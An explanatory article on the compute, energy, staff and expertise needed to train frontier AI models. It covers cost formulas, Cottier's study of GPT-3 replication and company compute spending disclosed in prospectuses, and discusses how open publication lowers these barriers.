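# Compute, energy and expertise as barriers to training frontier AI models, and how open publication lowers them

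## What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, which take in text, and often images and sound, and respond with text, computer code or actions on a computer. Few organisations can train one, because training takes thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, a great deal of text to learn from, and staff who know how to do it. Open publication, the free release of research papers, code, data or finished models, gives newcomers some of what they need.

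Economists call such requirements barriers to entry, but they have never agreed on a definition. George Stigler's narrow definition, from 1968, counts only costs that a newcomer must bear and firms already in the industry do not. Chips would hardly count, since established developers pay for theirs too. A wider definition, which suits AI better, includes anything a newcomer must have before it can compete and cannot get cheaply or quickly. The binding barrier is the one that holds a developer back. If a firm has money but there are no chips for sale, the binding barrier is chips, and more money would not help.

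### Inputs and stages

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the costs: accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI), fast memory, networking, data-centre space, electricity, cooling, engineers and repeated experiments. Fixed costs on this scale favour firms that can finance a project internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. There are also few suppliers. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the usual AI chip, in 2023, and that three companies held 74 per cent of the cloud market, where developers without their own data centres rent GPUs.

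Two of the inputs to training a frontier model have no list price. One is method, which includes how to arrange the model's parts, which text to mix in what proportions, and how fast to let the model change as it learns. The other is the skill of people who have trained such models before.

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest in a standard form. During the next stage, pre-training, the model predicts token after token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens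 or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model holds a broad range of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but more human labour, although synthetic data are reducing that labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from size alone. Finally, the developer releases the model, either closed, so that customers can use it only through the company's own service,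 or open-weight, so that anyone can download the parameters.

### Two formulas

The size of a training run follows from two numbers that developers often publish:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The rule's factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the rule in this form, which leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage. That work is small as long as the number of tokens in the passage is less than about twelve times the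 model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model).

"Active" matters because in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, therefore needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary (dense) model with 100 billion. The design saves no memory, because all the parameters still have to be stored. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, so storing them alone requires 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

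The second formula turns compute into money:

**Cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The bracket gives the work one chip actually does in an hour (3,600 seconds). Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the chip achieves. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, which has the same peak speed as Nvidia's widely used H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) modelled three-month runs and found that data movement begins to lower utilisation significantly once a run exceeds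 about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. It rents H100s at 2 dollars an hour each and reaches 35 per cent utilisation of their peak speed, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip.

| Quantity | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
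| Work per chip per hour | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Chip time | compute ÷ work per chip per hour | about 14 million GPU-hours |
| Cost | chip time × $2 | about $29 million |
| Chips | chip time ÷ 2,160 hours | about 6,700 |
| Power | chips × 1.4 kW | about 9 MW |

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip follows Epoch AI's method, which multiplies the chip's own 700 watts by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the building. The run draws as much power as about 7,000 US homes, by the OECD's rule of thumb that one megawatt equals the average use of about 800. The electricity is cheap compared with the chips. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 90 days of it cost about $1.6 million, which the rent already includes. Power becomes a separate barrier for a developer that builds rather than rents. 100,000 such chips on one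 site need about 140 megawatts, and the grid connection may be harder to get than the money to pay for the electricity.

The $29 million estimate is uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 as well as for their range of utilisation, and across those ranges the same model costs between $22 million and $101 million. Rents do vary that much. The price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023, $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $2.95 on 28 November 2026, at which the example would cost about $43 million.

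The resulting model would not be a frontier model either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over five times the compute in the example. It projects that about 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027. Under the example's assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million. This is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

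### What the sum leaves out

The $29 million covers one pre-training run in which nothing goes wrong. Before that run, a developer also pays for trial runs, synthetic data and models it never releases, which together usually use more compute than the final training run.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and the multiplier of 6 no longer applies because the model has to write long answers before they can be rewarded. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for each token written and another 6 for learning from it, plus 2 more if a second copy of the model serves as a reference, so the multiplier is 8 or 10. Utilisation is also lower, because writing text keeps chips less busy than training does. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, and the differing ranges suggest how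 little outsiders know about it. If the invented model writes one trillion tokens in this stage, at a multiplier of 8 and 5 per cent utilisation, the stage adds only 4 per cent to the compute but 31 per cent to the GPU-hours, or about $9 million.

Salaries, data licences and the cost of serving users are missing as well, and so is any guarantee that chips are available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who held chips would not give them up despite higher prices. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was describing a sudden oversupply. A lack of chips could therefore have held back a developer in March but not in November, even if its budget was the same.

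### What a developer can publish

A paper that explains how a developer built its model saves other people experiments. If it reports that one design trained stably at full size and another did not, readers don't have to test both themselves. Since experiments and other preparatory work take most of the compute, these savings could exceed any on the final run. Denain and Wu reason that a follower should be able to reach the same result for a fraction of the original cost, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

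Published code saves engineering time, because the software that spreads a model over thousands of chips and keeps them busy is hard to write. Good software also uses the chips more efficiently. A team that raises utilisation from 15 to 35 per cent needs less than half the chip time to train the same model. Published data save a newcomer from collecting and filtering text, and from running many of the trials that show which text is worth keeping.

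Developers who start from published weights don't have to repeat the pre-training run. Training the hypothetical model on 10 billion further tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 4,800 GPU-hours, and costs less than $10,000, compared with the $29 million the original developer paid. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats the release of parameters as an irreversible step that lets others get past the barrier of compute investment. But weights alone reveal little about how to make the next model, so a team that has only adapted other people's models may be no closer to pre-training its own.

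Training logs are the rarest of these publications. They record how the error fell from day to day, when the run crashed or went wrong, and what the staff changed in response. Much of what experienced engineers know is tacit knowledge, which they gained by doing the work and which papers do not fully convey. A log at least shows when they used it, and may help a newcomer avoid a failed run.

Open publication does not provide the chips or electricity needed for training. The OECD says open-source development lowers entry costs and puts pressure on established firms' prices, but that common standards can tie users to a few companies' products.

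### Three aims of a newcomer

How much a newcomer needs depends on its aim. To reach the frontier, it must match the largest current training runs and work out whatever the leaders keep secret. To follow some months behind, it can avoid the leaders' expensive mistakes by learning from their papers, from rumour and from how released models behave, or by training on those models' outputs, which is called distillation. It still needs a large training run of its own unless it starts from someone else's weights. Matching the frontier of a past year gets cheaper every year, whatever the newcomer does.

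Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Chip technology determines how many operations a dollar buys, and the quality of the methods determines how much performance those operations yield:

**performance = f_methods(f_chips(dollars spent))**

Training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect). In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy; by 2021 it cost $5. A given sum also buys more performance each year (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders move on to new capabilities as older ones spread.

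The argument assumes that everyone has equal access to the better methods, which depends largely on publication. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods and faster-growing budgets to widen the leaders' advantage. They expect the advantage to shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gives little advantage on that task.

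Counts of developers suggest that most entrants pursue the easier aims. The OECD reports that the number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. The number whose models offered the best quality available at their price rose from 2 to 8 over three years. The figure of 8 overstates how many had the most capable models, because a cheap model of middling quality can be the best at its price.

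## GPT-3 and the models that copied it, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper gave the model's design and training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software, so anyone who wanted their own GPT-3 had to train one. That summer the company began letting outside users send requests to the model over the internet.

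In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, finished in late 2022, Ben Cottier traced who built models like GPT-3 and how. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, using public documents and exchanges with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, learned by predicting the next token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of the nine met that definition. The other two, PanGu-α (from Huawei and several Chinese institutions) and GPT-NeoX-20B (from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on Discord), were weaker. Most of Cottier's figures are estimates, and he warns that many of the ranges span a factor of ten.

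### Seven months and twenty-three months

DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, finished training a better model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, in December 2020, within seven months of GPT-3's release. An openly released model of about GPT-3's quality took 23 months. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built OPT-175B as a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and released it in May 2022.

Cottier's two figures have different end points, because he counts to the end of training for Gopher and to Meta's release of the model for OPT-175B. The times to the end of training are seven months for Gopher and about 20 for OPT-175B. The times to publication are closer, at about 18 and 23 months, because DeepMind waited a year before announcing Gopher, and even then it released only a paper.

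The 23 months may also be too short. OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for an equal. But people who used both models found OPT much worse in practice, and in early 2023 Cottier wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. Meta also gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, a research collective led by the AI company Hugging Face, built it with computer time worth about 3 million euros, granted by French state agencies.

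### Where the savings came from

Cottier compared what GPT-3 and OPT-175B took to make. The brackets give the range in which he was 90 per cent confident.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
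| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run became about seven times cheaper, mostly because of better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent in 2022 and had 2.5 times the peak speed. The A100 also had more than twice the memory, so fewer chips could hold the model and they spent less time passing data to each other. Cottier puts the A100's whole advantage at up to six times. If it was six, everything else, including better software, made the run only about 1.2 times cheaper. If the chip is credited only with its higher peak speed, everything else made the run 2.8 times cheaper. Reported utilisation rose from 21 per cent for GPT-3 to 47 per cent for OPT-175B, but nobody has worked out how much of that rise came from the larger memory and how much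 from better software.

The better software was largely public. OpenAI had not explained how it spread GPT-3 over thousands of chips, but Nvidia offered Megatron-LM, a free program for training large models. In April 2021 Nvidia's researchers and their colleagues described how to split the training text, the model's layers and the arithmetic within each layer across chips at the same time. Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B, and the teams behind BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B used it with DeepSpeed, a similar program from Microsoft.

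Cottier also estimated how much time and compute particular publications saved. Copying training settings from the GPT-3 paper saved EleutherAI about a month of searching for its own (range zero to three months). Publishing all of a model's settings saves a copyist around 8 per cent of total compute (range 1 to 20 per cent). The lack of open training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months but OPT by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers to write its own. The lack of a large enough public dataset, and of code for making one, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. It built one, the Pile, which Meta then used for part of OPT's training text.

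A new method can save far more compute than a list of settings can. In March 2022 DeepMind published *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and the amount of training text. They showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model of 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. DeepMind published the scaling laws too late for Meta to use them in training OPT.

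The second row of the table cannot show how much publication saves on experiments, because Cottier assumed for both models that the whole project used about three times the compute of the final run. He based that figure on intuition and one expert's opinion. If Meta needed fewer trial runs because it could read OpenAI's paper, the estimate does not include that saving.

### How the capability spread

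Cottier distinguishes several routes besides open publication by which a capability spreads. In replication, someone else trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2 per cent of the original's scores. In incremental research, a developer makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.

Before Meta released OPT-175B, incremental research was the main route to a GPT-3-like model. Cottier found nine models developed this way, none with widely available weights. Some differed substantially from GPT-3. Naver, a South Korean internet company, trained its model on Korean, and DeepMind made Gopher larger. Researchers have good reason to change a model rather than just copy it, because a journal or a customer is more likely to want something new. Open publication became the main route once OPT-175B was released, because more people could get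 its weights than had ever worked on building a GPT-3-like model.

Cottier also estimates that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have taken about six months longer (range 1 to 18 months) to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier concludes that their main barrier was not knowing that such a large model would be worth the money. Publication of the GPT-3 paper removed that barrier, even though OpenAI had released no code.

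### Why Cottier ranks compute first and skill second

Smaller organisations faced a different barrier, the cost of compute. As far as Cottier could tell, every GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. He estimates that the average project's compute cost 16 times as much as its salaries (range 3 to 81) and about 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw training text. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. They may have run short of compute, although Cottier could not rule out a missed deadline or a technical fault.

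Salaries are a poor measure of skill, as he admits, because they leave out the difficulty of finding the right people. He thought a team needed at least two years' combined experience of training models with billions of parameters. His cost model shows how experience and money can replace each other:

**total cost = price of the final run at full chip speed × K × D ÷ U**

K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's, D is the share of the list price the developer pays for chips, and U is utilisation. GPT-3's training compute would have cost about $820,000 at Google's 2022 list price for A100s if the chips had run at full speed.

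Cottier compared two hypothetical teams. A leading laboratory owns its chips (D = 0.3), gets half their peak speed (U = 0.5) and uses twice the final run's compute in total, including experiments (K = 2). It pays about $1 million. Four people with two years' experience between them rent chips at a discount (D = 0.63), reach 30 per cent utilisation (U = 0.3) and use five times the final run's compute (K = 5). They pay about $8.6 million. Owning the chips accounts for a factor of about two of the difference. The remaining factor of about four comes from making fewer mistakes and keeping the chips busier, which depends mostly on skill.

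He picked these inputs because they seemed plausible, so the result is only an illustration. Still, it makes his ranking less clear, because a team may be short of compute partly because it wastes some, and experience would then help as much as a larger grant. The BLOOM project overcame both barriers with outside help. The French state provided the chips, and the project was open to anyone who could contribute. One of its main engineers thought that a few dozen people had worked on the model's design but probably only three on the engineering.

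### What the papers left out

Readers could use the settings in the GPT-3 paper to start a training run, but those settings were less help once something went wrong. Meta released OPT-175B with the logbook its engineers kept during training, and Zhang and colleagues summarised the problems in the accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022). Over two months, hardware failures forced staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swap out more than 100 servers. Several times, the model's errors rose sharply instead of falling, so the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) and resumed training. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but switched back when progress stalled.

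A finished paper usually reports only the training recipe, not these decisions about when to depart from it. Some later developers have published fuller logs.

EleutherAI was just as open about its problems with GPT-NeoX-20B. Its members needed two weeks of trial and error to get acceptable speed from the new cluster, because they had never worked with that kind of connection between chips. They wanted to keep every saved copy of the model but had set aside too little storage, so someone had to move files out by hand. The run crashed more than once because everyone forgot to do this. After training, a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model lowered its scores, and the group at first announced that the model performed worse than a smaller rival.

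The group had planned to stop training at about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done, but was surprised to find the model still improving, so it continued to 400 billion. The members understood why this had worked only when DeepMind's scaling laws appeared a few months later.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI is the only group in Cottier's study that set out to copy GPT-3 and did not succeed. This supports his ranking if the group stopped because it lacked chips, but offers very little support if its members simply lost interest in going further.

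EleutherAI's primary goal at the start, according to its *GPT-Neo* project page, was to build a model of GPT-3's size and make it free to the public. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Google lent them its own AI chips without charge, but VentureBeat reported that the team expected training a GPT-3-sized model on them to take at least two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that was moving into cloud computing, offered GPUs. It had no machine-learning engineers and wanted someone to test its hardware. A worldwide GPU shortage delayed the cluster, and the group did not start its training run until late 2021.

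EleutherAI, however, seems to have stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice, judging by its members' own account. The group says it trained large models only because researchers needed access to them and nobody else was providing it. By the end of 2022 others were, and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest freely available language model in the world when it was released that February, was tied with two others for sixth largest. The group turned to studying how models work, which it says had always been the plan.

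OPT-175B and BLOOM came out in May and July 2022, so they cannot explain why EleutherAI trained a model of 20 billion parameters in 2021. Compute was short at that time. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-NeoX-20B took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-3's total. The run lasted about 11 weeks, and at the same speed the cluster would have needed about 16 months to train GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, told Cottier that with more GPUs from CoreWeave the group could probably have trained a model the size of GPT-3, although he later put the odds that it had the necessary skill at 40 to 50 per cent.

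The objection is sound for the period from mid-2022 onward. EleutherAI did not try again, so its later record does not show whether it could have succeeded. In December 2022, Cottier judged that a group like EleutherAI could now use DeepMind's new scaling laws to match GPT-3 if it collected enough text.

EleutherAI was also short of paid working time, which fits neither explanation well. In 2021, when people kept asking when the larger model would arrive, Connor Leahy, one of the founders, wrote, "We all do this in our spare time". Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who drifted away or delivered late. Soon after the release, several leaders left for paid jobs at companies, and EleutherAI came to see the strain of doing research on top of a forty-hour job as its biggest obstacle. Cottier's comparison of compute with salaries leaves this out, because salaries are a small expense for a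 company that can already afford the chips. EleutherAI had borrowed its chips and paid no salaries, so it would have had to keep volunteers working through a 16-month run.

### Cheaper copies, dearer leaders

GPT-3 was getting cheaper to copy while the best models were getting more expensive. The access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe would produce both trends. The access effect is visible in the cost of the final training run for a model of GPT-3's level, which fell from about $12 million to $1.7 million with OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that using DeepMind's scaling laws and rented chips lowered it further, to about $1 million (range: $0.4 million to $2.6 million).

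The performance effect gives a leading developer a reason to spend more, because the developer can get a much better model for its money. In April 2022, a month before Meta released OPT-175B, Google published PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. PaLM was clearly better than GPT-3 and, as far as Cottier knew that November, the most expensive language model anyone had trained. By the time Meta had more or less caught up with GPT-3, GPT-3 was no longer at the frontier, and the cost of frontier training has kept growing since.

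Older capabilities now cost far less to reproduce. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open program for training a chat model from scratch. In January 2026 he reported matching GPT-2 on a standard set of tests in about three hours on a single server with eight H100s, for about $73. He put the original cost, in 2019, at about $43,000. Improvements in chips and methods together therefore cut the cost by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year.

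Estimates of how much better methods reduce the compute needed for training vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer who waits two years needs an eighth of the compute for the same performance, and cheaper chips would lower the cost further. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested some of the improvements one by one on small models and could not reproduce gains of that size. Most of the progress they could account for came from the switch to the *transformer*, the design that GPT-3 and nearly all later language models use, and its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. If they are right, better methods have helped developers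 with large budgets much more than those with small budgets, and the saving on training a GPT-2 is a poor guide to what a newcomer would save on a model near the frontier.

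## What OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on compute

The cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated that rate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* from 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released.

Their method charges a training run only for the value its hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. Chips lose value because better ones keep arriving, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip is worth 72 per cent of its price after a year:

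**Hardware cost of a run ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

A year has 8,760 hours, and the hardware loses value at a yearly rate of 0.32. If a developer buys a cluster for $100 million and immediately uses it for three months to train one model, about $8 million counts toward that model's cost. By this method, the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and that of Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices gave nearly the same growth rate, but costs were about twice as high on average. They probably overstate what large developers pay, since most own their chips or negotiate private rates.

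### Chips, servers, electricity and staff

The study also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments and pay for researchers and engineers.

| Part of the bill | Share of the total, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| AI chips | about 23–29% |
| Rest of the servers | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 9–13% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |
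| Research staff, including company shares | 29–49% |

Hardware as a whole makes up 47 to 64 per cent, and the figure for chips excludes the servers and the network.

The average project's compute cost 16 times as much as its salaries in Cottier's 2022 study, but hardware costs only about one to two times as much as staff in the 2024 study. Most of the change comes from the compute estimates. For GPT-3, the 2022 study used rental prices and put the whole project's compute at $49 million, while the 2024 study counts only the hardware's depreciation and puts it at $4 million. The 2024 study also includes the shares that companies give their staff. Without them, staff account for 19 to 33 per cent of the total. A developer that already owns its chips may therefore spend as much on people as on hardware, but compute would still be the larger expense for a newcomer that rents.

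The staff figures are rough. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues started from the list of contributors and assumed that a typical contributor spent 20 per cent of their time on the model and earned $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra, with 941 contributors, has the highest staff share. Cottier and colleagues think this share is unusually high, partly because Google uses its own chips, TPUs, which cost it less than buying another company's would. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of contributors grew from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million, while the staff share barely changed.

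If costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Companies rarely disclose how much compute each model used, so their financial accounts are better evidence for 2025 and 2026.

### Two prospectuses from Hong Kong

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, listed their shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The prospectuses they had to publish gave their spending on R&D compute, which is all the compute used to make models, including for experiments, synthetic data and failed runs. Denain and Wu worked out how much of that spending went on the final training runs of released models, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

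They converted the training compute of each released model into dollars with the cost formula from the $29 million example. They compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for compute some months before a model comes out. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its models from January to December 2025.

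| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Everything else | about $4.5 billion | about $109 million | about $189 million |

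All three companies spent most of their compute money on work other than training the models they released. The final training runs took a much smaller share than Cottier and colleagues assumed. They multiplied the final run's compute by 1.2 to 4 to cover a whole project, whereas OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs. The two multiples differ partly because a company's yearly bill also includes research for later models and models it never releases.

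The table shows spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments keep chips less busy when jobs fail and staff stop to find out why. If utilisation in experiments were half that in final runs, for example, a final run that took 10 per cent of the money would do about 18 per cent of the operations.

### The error bars and the video model

Most of the uncertainty in these shares comes from the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilisation and rental price, plus training compute where a developer had given too few details. In each combination they applied one price and one utilisation to all the models, because they judged that both depend mainly on the market and the period. Errors in either value do not average out across a company's models. If chips cost $3.00 an hour instead of $1.50, every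 run in the sum cost twice as much.

MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model that generates video. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. They say this is about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. The two shares can differ because middle estimates of very uncertain quantities do not have to add up.

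Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs falls from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent (range 6.4 to 23.5), or about $17 million. The 12.2 per cent figure is too low, because the calculation removes the cost of training Hailuo but leaves the cost of its experiments in the R&D total. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, final runs for the other models would make up about 18 per cent of the rest.

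The R&D totals may also be incomplete or wrong. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid other companies for compute, not hardware it owns, so the true share of its final runs is somewhat below 12.3 per cent. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives spending of $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu use for the twelve months ending on the same date. If the two figures count the same things, at least one is wrong. If the twelve-month figure is too low, the share calculated for MiniMax's final runs is overstated.

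### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu point out that if followers can skip experiments that the leaders have already done, they should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. It may also have had another shortcut, since Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's.

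Three cases are too few to be conclusive, and the evidence from MiniMax depends on including its video models. Without them, MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's.

A more basic problem with using the share as a test is that published methods can make the final run cheaper as well as reduce the number of experiments. If both costs halve, the share stays the same even though the follower has saved half the money. A follower might also spend its savings on testing its own ideas. Z.ai may therefore have saved a lot from other people's work despite its low share, and MiniMax may have saved nothing, since an expensive video model could explain its high share.

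Total spending by itself is no better a guide. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, but it was making more capable models, and making them earlier, when a given level of performance cost more. A proper test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same capability.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made the largest disclosure so far on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. A week later it amended the document to add results for July to September, which auditors had not yet checked.

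Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in those three months, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Both rates are faster than the 2.4 times a year for single training runs, but the totals also include the cost of serving customers, which has grown with sales. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That was just under half its revenue, and the proportion rose to nearly 60 per cent in the third quarter.

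Using press reports by The Information, Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. If its final training runs used between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of R&D compute, the range among the other three companies, they cost between about $390 million and $930 million in total for all the models released from that year's work.

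The same breakdown shows how differently these companies pay for their research:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | not separated | $48 million | $72 million |

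Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on R&D compute and MiniMax nearly three times, so investors had to pay for most of it. Both companies spent two and a half to three times as much on R&D compute as on staff. These figures, from company accounts, suggest that compute still costs developers that rent their chips far more than staff does.

### How developers get chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown mainly by renting compute. Anthropic's three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026 it also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, which owns large numbers of Nvidia chips. Forlini describes software that Anthropic wrote to divide its work among four makes of chip, to avoid depending on one supplier. The company says this took years of investment. A newcomer would have to make the same investment or accept whatever terms a single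 supplier offers.

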